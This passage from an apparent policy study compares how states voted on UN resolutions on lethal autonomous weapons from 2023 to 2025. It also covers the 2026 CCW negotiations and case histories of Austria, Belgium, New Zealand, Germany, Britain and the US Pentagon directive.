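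Austria and its co-sponsors then retreated on this point. The 2025 text only encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges" instead of calling another round of consultations. But it also asked the CCW's parties to finish the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", which was new. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) describes the result as a "modest approach" meant to support the Geneva talks without prejudging them.

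States therefore voted on different proposals in different years. A government that disliked the New York consultations but accepted the talks in Geneva might have abstained in 2024 and voted yes in 2025 without changing its policy.

### Twenty-two states compared

The table below shows the plenary votes alongside regime type and military exposure. The regime ratings come from the 2025 edition of the annual survey by Freedom House, an American organisation that scores political rights and civil liberties. There is no comparable index for exposure, so those ratings are judgements. "High" means a state is at war or plans for war with a named adversary. "Medium" means it has a large arms industry or fights abroad, but does not face a hostile army at its border on the scale that South Korea does. The remaining states are "low".

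*General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (United Nations, 2025) lists only the states that voted against or abstained in the 2025 vote. Sixteen members did not vote, so an unlisted state either voted yes or was one of those sixteen.

| State | Freedom House rating | Military exposure | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | Free | Low | Yes | Yes | Yes or absent |
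| Belgium | Free | Low | Yes | Yes | Yes or absent |
| Brazil | Free | Low | Yes | Yes | Yes or absent |
| New Zealand | Free | Low | Yes | Yes | Yes or absent |
| Mexico | Partly Free | Low | Yes | Yes | Yes or absent |
| Kazakhstan | Not Free | Low | Yes | Yes | Yes or absent |
| Zimbabwe | Not Free | Low | Yes | Yes | Yes or absent |
| Britain | Free | Medium | Yes | Yes | Yes or absent |
| France | Free | Medium | Yes | Yes | Yes or absent |
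| Türkiye | Not Free | Medium | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| Estonia | Free | High | Yes | Abstained | Yes or absent |
| Finland | Free | High | Yes | Yes | Yes or absent |
| Israel | Free | High | Abstained | Abstained | No |
| Poland | Free | High | Yes | Abstained | Abstained |
| South Korea | Free | High | Yes | Yes | Yes or absent |
| United States | Free | High | Yes | Yes | No |
| India | Partly Free | High | No | Abstained | Yes or absent |
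| Pakistan | Partly Free | High | Yes | Yes | Yes or absent |
| Ukraine | Partly Free | High | Yes | Abstained | Yes or absent |
| China | Not Free | High | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| Russia | Not Free | High | No | No | No |
| Saudi Arabia | Not Free | High | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |

The 2024 vote is the best one to cross-tabulate because its roll call is complete and far fewer states were missing than in 2023. Each cell gives the number of states that voted yes.

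| Military exposure | Free | Partly Free | Not Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 of 4 | 1 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Medium | 2 of 2 | None in the table | 0 of 1 |
| High | 3 of 6 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

All seven states with low exposure voted yes, whatever their regime, but only four of the twelve with high exposure did. This is roughly what realists would expect. Regime type also seems to matter, but only among exposed states: half the democracies voted yes, while China, Russia and Saudi Arabia all withheld support. Because this group has only three non-democracies, one different vote would change the comparison considerably. Counting Britain and France as highly exposed would raise the share of exposed democracies voting yes to five out of eight and sharpen the contrast with the non-democracies.

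These 22 states are not a random sample, since most were chosen for their importance to the argument. The full list of states that voted no or abstained partly corrects the impression they give. Countries that Freedom House rates Not Free, about three in ten worldwide, made up 12 of the 15 states on that list in 2023, 9 of 18 in 2024 and 9 of 13 in 2025. They were over-represented every year, but most Not Free states neither voted no nor abstained, and Cuba, Kazakhstan and Venezuela co-sponsored the 2025 text. The list included one state rated Free in 2023 (Israel), six in 2024 and four in 2025.

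The full list also includes states with no obvious military reason to object, such as Fiji and Nicaragua in 2024 and Argentina and Burundi in 2025. Diplomatic alignment, which neither regime type nor exposure captures, may explain some of these cases. On the day Argentina abstained on autonomous weapons, it was also the only state besides Israel and the United States to vote against a resolution on a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East. Belarus, Russia's ally, opposed the autonomous weapons text in all three years.

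Heavy investment in military AI is a weak predictor of how a state votes. Human Rights Watch (2024) named China, India, Iran, Israel and Türkiye as large investors among the states that withheld support in 2023. But the United States, South Korea and Britain, which it had earlier described in similar terms, all voted yes that year.

### How eight governments voted over time

The most important change came from the United States, which voted yes in 2023 and 2024 but no in 2025, after the Trump administration took office. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports a similar change on a companion resolution about military AI in general, which suggests a wider shift in policy rather than an objection to wording in Austria's text. The US position on a treaty changed much less than the votes might imply, because the United States had not supported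 a binding instrument even when it voted yes.

Russia voted no every time. In the 2023 committee debate, its delegate argued that the resolution was "aimed at undermining" the experts' group in Geneva, according to the UN General Assembly's verbatim record. This was a convenient argument for a state that can block any decision in that group. It became harder to make when the 2025 text dropped the New York consultations and endorsed the Geneva group's work, but Russia still voted no.

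China abstained in all three years, although it called for a ban on use in 2018. The UN library's catalogue entry for the General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) lists China and Russia among the additional sponsors. The listing is probably a mistake, since China abstained on that text and Russia opposed it.

India moved from voting no to abstaining, and in 2025 it was listed among neither the votes against nor the abstentions. It has long held that the CCW is the right place for these talks. The 2025 resolution was closer to that view than its predecessor, so the latest change may reflect the resolution's wording rather than a shift in India's position. The wording cannot explain the earlier change from no to abstention, because the 2024 resolution moved more of the discussion away from the CCW to New York.

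Israel abstained twice and then voted no alongside the United States. South Korea voted yes in 2023 and 2024 and did not vote against or abstain in 2025. Both are exposed democracies, so neither regime type nor exposure explains why they voted differently. South Korea's record shows that an exposed technology leader can support these resolutions, though it has not had to give up anything to do so. Türkiye, a NATO member that exports armed drones, abstained throughout.

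Ukraine voted yes in 2023, abstained in 2024 and was not listed among the opponents or abstainers in 2025. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Romania did the same. Human Rights Watch (2024) observed that many of the states that opposed or abstained in 2024 were investing heavily in military AI. Ukraine was at war with Russia during all three votes, so the threat from Russia alone cannot explain why it abstained only in 2024. The New York consultations may be the reason, but then Poland should also have stopped abstaining in 2025, and it did not.

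### The September 2026 text

The Assembly's resolutions left the drafting to the CCW's group of governmental experts in Geneva. In 2023 the parties to the CCW had instructed that group to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its ...", which left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. The Dutch chair wrote the elements into a draft known as the rolling text and revised it from session to session.

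The number of states that had declared themselves ready to use this text as a basis for negotiations rose from 42 in September 2025 to more than 70 by September 2026, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), by Automated Decision Research, the coalition's research arm. That is over half the number of parties. These declarations are somewhat better evidence than votes in New York because they concern a specific draft and a specific next step.

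On 5 September 2026 the group agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons systems. An AFP report, Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), called it a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The agreement mattered partly because China and others had for years cited the lack of a definition as a difficulty. But the text was not binding, and consensus may have required major concessions. Human rights groups said the text weakened protections for civilians, according to a machine-written entry in an incident database, OECD's *128 Countries Agree on Non-Binding Framework to Regulate Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

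### The Seventh Review Conference

The CCW's parties hold a review conference about every five years, and it can set the direction of later work. The sixth, in December 2021, ended with an agreement to keep talking, although the Red Cross and several campaign groups had pressed for negotiations (Al Arabiya, *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate ‘killer robots’*, 2021). The seventh opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had set the end of that year as the deadline for a treaty. In a video message, he urged delegates to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, 2026).

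Before the meeting, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that the parties launch treaty negotiations. None of these countries is a security-exposed technology leader. The United States proposed a five-year, non-binding alternative. Russia argued that the law of war already governs autonomous weapons and raised procedural objections. According to Jurist, a legal news site, Russia also relied on its own earlier paper, in which it said that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

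The treaty proposal went to the conference without any of Europe's main military powers among its seven sponsors. Britain, France and Germany had all voted for the Assembly's resolutions in 2023 and 2024, but did not sponsor the proposal. France and Germany had suggested a political declaration as early as 2017, and Britain has usually maintained that existing law is enough. France was one of the 42 states ready to negotiate on the rolling text, but their statement referred only to "an instrument", so a government could sign it and still prefer something non-binding.

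Halfway through the week, the Stop Killer Robots coalition published its count of supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the same 98 as "supporting or open to negotiating" such an instrument, which is a weaker claim. A Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, put the number of states backing binding rules at around 100.

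Ninety-eight is a large majority of 128 parties. It would exceed the 86 votes needed under the two-thirds rule that governments used for the landmine treaty, if all 98 were parties and those merely open to a treaty voted for one. But Stop Killer Robots (2023) already counted 100 states in favour of negotiating new law in the autumn of 2023. The two counts give no sign that the number of supporters rose in three years, though they may not cover the same forum or use the same test. The number willing to negotiate on an actual draft did grow.

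The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November. The parties gave the experts' group two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an international instrument, but put off deciding whether it would be legally binding. Once the drafting is done, the group is to recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Reuters attributed the weak outcome mainly to Russia, and said the United States and Israel also opposed binding rules. No roll-call record exists to check this against, and other opponents may have stayed quiet while those three objected.

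### Progress or failure

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, and his foreign ministry called the outcome a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but admitted that one could see the glass as half full or half empty. Both spoke for institutions with an interest in the conference succeeding. An unnamed diplomat gave Reuters a similar but more grudging assessment, saying that the military powers had imposed many obstacles but that a protocol "remains a possibility, and with a short-term mandate".

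The CCW group's task was previously to formulate elements, but it must now produce an instrument by a fixed date. It also starts with a definition that all the parties have accepted. Even if the CCW never adopts the finished draft, the draft's supporters could take it to the General Assembly, as the backers of the Arms Trade Treaty did in 2013.

The Red Cross said it regretted that the parties had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said governments had settled for talking about the issue "for the 14th year, while these weapons enable atrocities". The Associated Press's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes both Stop Killer Robots and Tegmark, as well as Brazil's ambassador. The ambassador had proposed the negotiations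 and thought technology was moving faster than diplomacy. Deen's headline called the result a "dead end".

Critics are right that the parties made no progress on the question that divided them, whether the rules will be binding, but "dead end" is too strong for a process with two more years of meetings ahead. The new mandate, like the 2023 one, leaves the nature of the instrument open. The group will also still decide by consensus, so any state that refused a binding text in 2026 can refuse it again in 2028. The campaign's main demand was a treaty by 2026, and by that measure it failed. The group did make progress in drafting, but the value of that work depends on whether supporters are prepared to complete a treaty outside the group.

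### What the votes cannot show

A government can vote yes in the Assembly while committing itself to very little. The United States voted for the resolution twice without supporting a treaty or cancelling a weapon as a result, and South Korea's yes votes committed it to equally little. Both countries voted yes in 2024, so that year's roll call is not a reliable list of governments ready to accept limits. A no vote is often more informative, because a state that votes with a small minority loses some goodwill. The American switch to no in 2025 is therefore better evidence of hostility to the process than the two earlier votes were of support.

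Paragraph votes and sponsorship show a little more than the final vote. States sometimes vote separately on single paragraphs, and Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023) records 11 such votes in the committee that year. A delegation can thus reject the passages that matter to it and still support the whole resolution, or abstain on some paragraphs and oppose others, as Russia did. Sponsors attach their names before they know the result. Counting Austria, there were 42 sponsors at the committee stage in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 31 in 2025. By this measure, active support fell after the first year, while the number of yes votes in the plenary rose.

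It is even harder to tell from a roll call whether campaigners changed anyone's mind. The coalition campaigned publicly for yes votes in 2023, and 164 states then voted yes in the committee, but most of them would very probably have done so anyway. More than a dozen governments were absent from the December plenary, although states in their regions had held conferences on autonomous weapons that year. Their absence had more to do with timing than with their views on weapons. The governments that hosted those conferences, such as Costa Rica and the Philippines, were already sympathetic, so their later support does not show that the conferences worked.

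A better test would compare governments that campaigners lobbied hard with similar ones they left alone, or use process tracing on a government that changed its vote. The four governments that moved to yes in 2024 would be reasonable cases to start with. One of them, Mali, had been among only four opponents in 2023. Its new vote might reflect lobbying by campaigners, a request from another African government or a different reading of the new text, and the UN's record of the vote would be the same in each case.

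## Case histories from democracies under less military threat

Domestic records can show some of what a roll-call vote omits, such as who lobbied a government, which officials agreed with them and what the armed forces did afterwards. In Austria, Belgium, New Zealand, Germany and Britain, campaigners could organise freely and meet officials, and none of the five countries had a hostile army at its border. Yet the governments' positions differ widely. Austria leads the push for a treaty, while Britain was still resisting binding rules in November 2026.

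### Austria, Belgium and New Zealand

When the UN's Human Rights Council first discussed killer robots in May 2013, Austria expressed interest only in discussing their "multi-sectoral nature", according to the 2020 Human Rights Watch survey. Five years later it called for a ban on autonomous weapons that are not under meaningful human control, and in August 2018 it joined Brazil and Chile in formally proposing treaty negotiations. Alexander Schallenberg, the foreign minister, repeated the call for a ban at the General Assembly in 2019. In April 2024 his ministry hosted a conference in Vienna that drew more than 140 countries.

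Campaigners worked through the foreign ministry, which probably needed little persuading. Austria is neutral under its constitution, and its diplomats had already helped lead the negotiations on the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. One of them, Alexander Kmentt, later led Austria's work on autonomous weapons. Campaigners could have persuaded the ministry between 2013 and 2018, but a ministry with this record might have reached the same position by itself. Austria has mainly committed diplomatic effort to the issue. At the March 2026 session of the Geneva experts' group, Automated Decision Research counted more interventions from Austria than from any other country except Russia.

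After Belgian researchers in AI and robotics signed an open letter supporting a ban on autonomous weapons, Belgium's parliament adopted a resolution in July 2018 calling for a ban on their use. The resolution did not legally bind the government or the army. Belgium had gone much further with earlier weapons, becoming the first country to ban landmines by law in 1995 and cluster munitions in 2006.

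Belgian officials were slow to follow parliament. In November 2019 they acknowledged only that a prohibition would need international support. In September 2025 Belgium was one of 42 states that declared themselves ready to negotiate, and a year later it co-sponsored the proposal for treaty talks. This order of events is consistent with parliamentary pressure, but the government took seven years to sign the joint statement, and Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* lists 15 other NATO members among the signatories.

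Campaigners in New Zealand had the unusual advantage of a minister for disarmament and arms control, a post that dates from the country's nuclear-free legislation of 1987. A national campaign against killer robots had been active since 2013, and Mary Wareham, who coordinated the international coalition from Human Rights Watch, is a New Zealander. Yet New Zealand was not among the 30 countries that Human Rights Watch listed in 2020 as calling for a ban. The government changed its position in late 2021, when Phil Twyford, the disarmament minister, announced that it would seek new international law to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others, which was close to what the coalition proposed.

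Twyford's Labour Party lost office in 2023, but the National-led government that replaced it joined the September 2025 statement, so the policy did not depend on one minister. The policy may also have caused friction with Australia, New Zealand's closest ally, which was developing and testing autonomous weapons and whose foreign minister had called a ban premature in 2018.

The campaign is not known to have changed a weapons purchase in Austria, Belgium or New Zealand. None of the three was among the eight countries that the Human Rights Watch survey named as investing in autonomous weapons.

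### Germany before and after the invasion of Ukraine

German campaigners mainly lobbied the political parties and the foreign ministry. Facing Finance, a Berlin group that monitors investment in arms, coordinated the national campaign. The foreign ministry also paid for an international panel of researchers, run from a Berlin think tank, to study how states could regulate autonomous weapons, so the government was in effect funding some of the expertise that campaigners relied on.

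In Germany, the opening came through coalition agreements, which parties negotiate before they govern together. In 2018 the Christian Democrats and Social Democrats promised to reject autonomous weapons outside human control and seek to outlaw them worldwide. The Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats made a similar promise in November 2021. That December, UNA-UK's *Historic opportunity to regulate killer robots fails*, a press release written by the international campaign, cited the later promise as a sign that governments might start a treaty process outside Geneva.

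Both promises were easier to keep than they sound. The German verb *ächten* can mean to ban something by law or merely to condemn it. The 2021 text also applied only to weapons "completely" beyond human control, and a weapon can have a great deal of autonomy without meeting that description.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 raised the military value of drones and made it politically riskier to appear unprepared. Germany is therefore a useful test because policy before and after the invasion can be compared within one country.

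| | Before February 2022 | After February 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition agreements | Promises in 2018 and 2021 to have autonomous weapons outlawed | The 2025 agreement lists AI and unmanned systems, including armed ones, among technologies for the armed forces |
| Diplomacy | Proposed a political declaration with France in 2017; held an online forum for more than 60 countries in 2020 | Ready to negotiate on the Geneva draft in 2025; preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol in 2026 |
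| Drones | No armed drones; the Social Democrats blocked arming them in December 2020 | Parliament approved missiles for Heron TP drones in April 2022; the army began testing loitering munitions in 2025 |

After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Germany's weapons purchases changed much more than its diplomacy did. Germany began buying loitering munitions, which are drones that circle over an area and then dive onto a target. A few years earlier, its politicians had been unable to agree even on arming a remotely piloted drone. The invasion does not explain all of this change, because the coalition agreement of November 2021 had accepted armed drones three months before the war.

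Germany did not break its promise by buying armed drones and loitering munitions. A remotely piloted drone is not autonomous, and neither is a loitering munition if an operator approves each target. But the purchases do make the promise harder to keep, because new software could make the munitions autonomous.

Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, cites a Politico report that Germany was cautious about a binding protocol in 2026. This is weak evidence that the war changed German policy, because Germany had preferred a political declaration five years before the invasion. Creutz (2026), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, lists Germany among the leading supporters of the two-tier approach, which would ban some systems and regulate the rest, but notes that its supporters would accept either a treaty or soft law. Germany could therefore support the content of the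 campaigners' demand but not its legal form.

There is one sign that the Geneva talks affected German doctrine. The defence journalist Wiegold (2026) reports in *UN und Rotes Kreuz dringen auf Regeln für autonome Waffensysteme* that the experts' debate led people to see context-dependent human control as an important requirement, and that the idea has entered the German armed forces' AI concept. This happened four years into the war, when a realist would have expected the army to shed restrictions. How restrictive the concept is depends on what counts as control.

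Members of the German parliament have begun to ask when a person's part in a decision to use an autonomous weapon amounts to effective control. The Bundestag's *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (November 2026), a research paper written for one member, examines that question under existing law. Its criteria include whether the operator understands the system, can predict what it will do and can intervene in time. The paper treats swarms and weapons that have lost their data link as special cases because a person may have little chance to intervene in either.

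Some on the German left think the government has kept too much freedom for itself on lethal autonomous weapons. Fersen (2026) argues in *Deutschland lässt sich die Tür bei letalen autonomen Waffensystemen offen* ("Germany Is Keeping the Door Open on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems") that the use of force should remain exclusively in human hands. Neither the coalition promises nor the AI concept clearly rules out these weapons.

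### Britain

Under most theories of advocacy, Britain should have been one of the easier governments to influence. UNA-UK, a charity that promotes the work of the United Nations, has campaigned on autonomous weapons since 2013 and hosts the national coalition. One member of that coalition is Article 36, whose managing director also coordinated Stop Killer Robots. An informal cross-party group in Parliament questioned ministers so often that UNA-UK described a "huge increase" in scrutiny over two years. In late 2021 the BBC devoted part of its Reith Lectures, a prestigious annual series, to the subject, and the lecturer, Stuart Russell, compared the mass production of cheap lethal drones to "selling nuclear weapons in Tesco".

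None of this moved the government towards a treaty. UNA-UK's *Crucial UN meeting on killer robots as Reith Lectures highlight growing concern* named Britain, India, Russia and the United States among the states that used the consensus rule to block progress that December.

Campaigners had more success with doctrine. For years the Ministry of Defence had defined an autonomous system as one capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction". No existing weapon met that description, so Britain could promise not to build autonomous weapons and still give nothing up. In April 2018 a House of Lords committee on AI said the definition differed from those of most other governments.

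In 2022, with its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy, the ministry published a different policy, which rejected any weapon that would find, choose and strike its targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". The British campaign group Article 36, in *New UK Government position on “autonomous weapons”*, called the recognition of a line significant but complained that the policy lacked detail. The wording leaves the ministry to decide how much involvement a given context requires. It is also similar to the German army's phrase, so a government that was ready to negotiate and one that was not have adopted much the same doctrine.

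The House of Lords returned to the subject in 2023 with a special committee on AI in weapon systems. Its members included a former head of the armed forces and Des Browne, a former defence secretary. Richard Moyes of Article 36 gave evidence in June. His single recommendation, according to Article 36's *Lords Inquiry on AI in weapons systems*, was that Britain join that autumn's General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons.

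Britain voted for the resolution, so Moyes succeeded as measured by preference attainment. But most other governments, including the United States, also voted for it, and the Lords had not yet published their inquiry's report. Britain's vote is therefore poor evidence that either the inquiry or Moyes changed British policy.

The committee published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, on 1 December 2023. It urged the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, ensure human control throughout a weapon's life, and lead efforts towards an effective international instrument, though it did not insist on a treaty. The government replied in February 2024 that it did not intend to adopt an official definition. Parliament had held a serious inquiry and taken evidence from campaigners, but it could not make ministers accept the recommendations.

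One of the main reasons British ministers and officials have given for declining a treaty is that autonomous weapons might make war more humane. Replying to a letter from campaigners, the Ministry of Defence told UNA-UK that technology could help armies comply with the law of war, and that a binding instrument which hampered its legitimate development "would be counterproductive". Another reason is that law is too blunt a tool. At the 2023 Geneva talks, the United Kingdom argued in *Risk mitigation and confidence-building measures* that complex, fast-moving technologies need rules tailored to each technology and use, which a treaty could not adequately provide.

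The third reason concerns the forum. In Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2025), Foreign Office minister Stephen Doughty defended the CCW, arguing that its conclusions will matter most because it is "inclusive, expert and consensus based". This argument has some merit, but Britain joined the landmine and cluster munition treaties even though China, Russia and the United States did not. The United Kingdom's 2025 working paper for the CCW still calls those treaties "a crucial part of the humanitarian disarmament architecture" and says Britain will keep urging other states to join.

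The argument about the forum also does not explain why Britain would not support negotiations inside the CCW, the forum it preferred. Britain did not join the September 2025 joint statement calling for such talks. Two months later, it praised the rolling text in a working paper, but only as a basis for "further discussions and deliberations". According to Article 36, Britain had also helped to lead a statement in New York in May 2025 that described the CCW as the best opportunity for progress. The group believes the statement was meant to stop states from discussing the issue elsewhere.

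Campaigners hoped a change of government would help. After Labour won the 2024 election, Article 36's *Why the new UK government should support a treaty on autonomous weapons* appealed to the party's promises on international law. That September the new prime minister, Keir Starmer, told the General Assembly that armies were deploying AI "without agreed rules" and that Britain would lead again. Labour members of Parliament chaired two round tables on the subject in 2025. Yet the policy hardly changed, which Article 36 blamed on the "knee-jerk anxiety" of the bureaucracy. This continuity suggests that the policy came more from the defence and foreign ministries than from party politics.

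The officials may also have had a strategic reason. The government's 2025 Strategic Defence Review, quoted by UNA-UK, warned that Britain's competitors "are unlikely to adhere to common ethical standards". A government that believes this would expect little restraint from its competitors even if it showed restraint itself.

By late 2026 Britain had more to lose from a treaty than when the campaign began. In *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, Cole and Wilkinson (2026) report that Britain's Defence Investment Plan allocates over $6.6 billion to autonomous systems by 2030. In August the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, signed an agreement that lets Britain train its military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data, and in September he announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy. Cole and Wilkinson stress how heavily Britain relies on American technology.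 This reliance gives Britain a reason to avoid rules that Washington rejects, even where British forces could accept them.

Britain's diplomatic position was much the same. On 20 October, the Foreign Office answered a parliamentary question about regulating military AI by listing a UN resolution, a series of international meetings on responsible military AI, and work with NATO, but did not mention a treaty (UK Parliament, *Armed Conflict*, 2026). At the Review Conference a month later, two European Union diplomats told Politico that Britain was among the states resisting binding rules. The diplomats were anonymous and on the other side of the argument, but their account fits what the government had said in public.

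Voters put little visible pressure on ministers. Bailey's petition to Parliament, *Seek legally binding international rules on military AI and autonomous weapons*, opened on 16 October 2026 and collected 212 signatures in its first weeks. It needed 10,000 for a government reply. A new petition without much publicity is a poor measure of opinion, but ministers who ignored the campaign had no obvious reason to fear losing their seats.

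### Whether these states had anything to give up

A realist can explain all five histories without appealing to persuasion. Austria, Belgium and New Zealand supported a treaty because they had no such weapons to lose. Germany made a promise that still allowed it to buy what it needed. Britain, which was investing heavily in autonomous systems, refused to support a treaty. In terms of the earlier inequality, the first three countries gave up almost no military advantage, so even slight political pressure would have been enough.

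The main problem with this account is that many other states had just as little to lose and did not act. Canada said it had "no plans to ever acquire" fully autonomous weapons, and in December 2019 its prime minister told his foreign minister to advance international efforts to ban them. But when Human Rights Watch published its survey in 2020, Canadian officials still had not supported a treaty. Croatia, which seriously doubted that existing law was adequate, had not called for a treaty either. Having little to lose may have been necessary for early support, but it was not sufficient.

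Austria and New Zealand may have moved early because campaigners had allies in the ministries. Alliances are another plausible explanation. Canada and Croatia belong to NATO, whose strongest member opposed a treaty, while Austria and New Zealand do not. Belgium is also in NATO, and its parliament moved before its government did. Alliance pressure fits the order in which governments moved at least as well as persuasion does, though it does not explain why Austria led when several other neutral European states did not.

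The later support may have required little sacrifice from any government. Article 36 points out that the draft the 42 states accepted as a basis for negotiations in 2025 contained no ban on autonomous weapons that target people. A government could agree to negotiate on it and still expect to keep most of what its army wanted.

Internal papers could help to distinguish persuasion from convenience. If New Zealand's defence officials told ministers in 2021 that they would lose nothing from a ban, that supports the realist account. If they objected and Twyford won the argument using the campaign's evidence, then persuasion influenced the decision. The papers might also show whether Australian objections came up. In Belgium, researchers would need to know whether the foreign ministry changed its position because members of parliament kept asking about the 2018 resolution, or because France and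 Germany had changed theirs.

Purchasing decisions would be even stronger evidence, because a government that turns down a useful weapon gives up military capability for its principles. Germany is the most likely place to find such a case. Its army is testing munitions that could lose contact with their operators because of Russian jamming, so a version that could choose a target and finish the attack alone would be more useful in a war. If Germany refused to buy that version because of its rule on human control, while the threat from Russia remained, having little to give up would no longer be an adequate explanation for such restraint.

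## Case histories from technology leaders with armed rivals

The United States, Israel, South Korea, India and Ukraine are each fighting a named enemy or preparing to, and each is adding autonomy to its weapons. They would all give up a good deal by accepting limits on those weapons. All five are electoral democracies, though India restricts campaign groups and Ukraine has postponed elections during the war. Campaigners have won very little from these countries' defence ministries, but they have had more success with universities and companies, at least for a time.

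### The Pentagon's directive after 2012

American campaigners have unusual advantages. Human Rights Watch is based in New York, Harvard's law clinic supplies research, and senators take up the issue. The Pentagon also publishes its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, so critics can compare successive versions.

The Pentagon reissued the 2012 directive in 2017 without substantive change, then replaced it with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* on 25 January 2023. The Pentagon has to update or cancel its directives within ten years, which explains the timing better than outside pressure does. Breaking Defense reported that Michael Horowitz, the official who oversaw the revision, called it "not a major policy change" and pointed out that it prohibited no particular weapon.

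Human Rights Watch (2023) and the Harvard clinic compared the two texts closely. Both versions require "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and neither defines "appropriate". These were some of the changes:

| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Minimise failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties" | Phrase deleted |
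| Reliability | Procedures to "ensure" that systems are robust | Testing to provide "sufficient confidence" that they are |
| Limits on an attack | A time frame | A time frame and a geographic area |
| Duties | "Shall" | "Will" |

The department's style guide forbids "shall", and an official told campaigners that this was why the directive now says "will", a change that had looked like a weakening. The directive also dropped the word "control", which is central to the coalition's demands and which American diplomats had long objected to in Geneva. The official explained that the word had raised questions about what it meant and how it differed from judgement, so it was "cleaner" to drop it. Critics may therefore have prompted the deletion, the opposite of what they wanted, by turning an ordinary engineering term into a contested one.

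The geographic limit is the provision most likely to have been a concession to advocates. Human Rights Watch welcomed it, and the Red Cross had asked states in 2021 to limit where and for how long autonomous weapons operate. But commanders had their own reason to favor the limit, since they also want to know where a weapon will go, and no public record shows who proposed it. The Pentagon briefed campaigners on 30 January, five days after issuing the text, when they could ask for explanations but it was too late to ask for amendments.

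Campaigners also wanted to know how the Pentagon applied its own rules. In 2019 a spokesperson said that no weapon had needed the senior review that the directive requires for some systems. Asked again in 2023, an official would not discuss individual weapons, and DefenseScoop (2026) still described the department as "largely unforthcoming". Congress has since obtained slightly more information. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws, records a new duty to notify Congress when officials waive the review. This is fairly close to Human Rights Watch's 2023 request for transparent reviews and limited waivers, though Congress has its own reasons to monitor the Pentagon.

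President Trump then signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* on 5 June 2026, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the text every year. The memorandum blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and justifies speed by citing rivals who use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". In an older version of this argument, recorded in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, senior officers say the United States may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do.

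In a letter, Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, asked the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, how he would protect testing and human judgement in a rapid rewrite of the directive on autonomous weapons (Gallego 2026). A defence official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The directive does not guarantee this, because it allows such weapons if senior officials approve them.

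Congress took more interest than it had in 2023. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules on autonomous weapons into its draft of the annual defence bill. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down, and that the military would have to keep records of how it selected targets. The committee also wanted a register of failures and near misses, and a ban on letting AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon. Much of this is what campaigners mean by control, though the draft does not use the word. Democrats wrote the language, but the Republican majority accepted it. In the same draft, the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and the House version leaves more to the Pentagon's discretion. Liang thought final passage was uncertain.

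American diplomats meanwhile continued to argue that existing law is enough. At the Geneva talks in March 2026, they rejected the term "human control" and offered "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation that follows the negotiations.

Spending and organisation changed much faster than doctrine. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the Pentagon set up an autonomous warfare group in late 2025 with a budget of $225 million, then requested about $54 billion for it for fiscal year 2027. In September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it should begin operating by 1 October 2027. Fourteen years of criticism have left the United States with a detailed review procedure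 and perhaps a geographic limit, but have not visibly slowed the programme.

CSIS also wants the directive to cover software that selects targets and directs weapons, because the decision to strike increasingly happens there. Stop Killer Robots widened its remit to targeting software in 2025 for much the same reason. The two agree on what the rules should cover but on little else, because CSIS wants the United States to field autonomous systems sooner.

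### Israel

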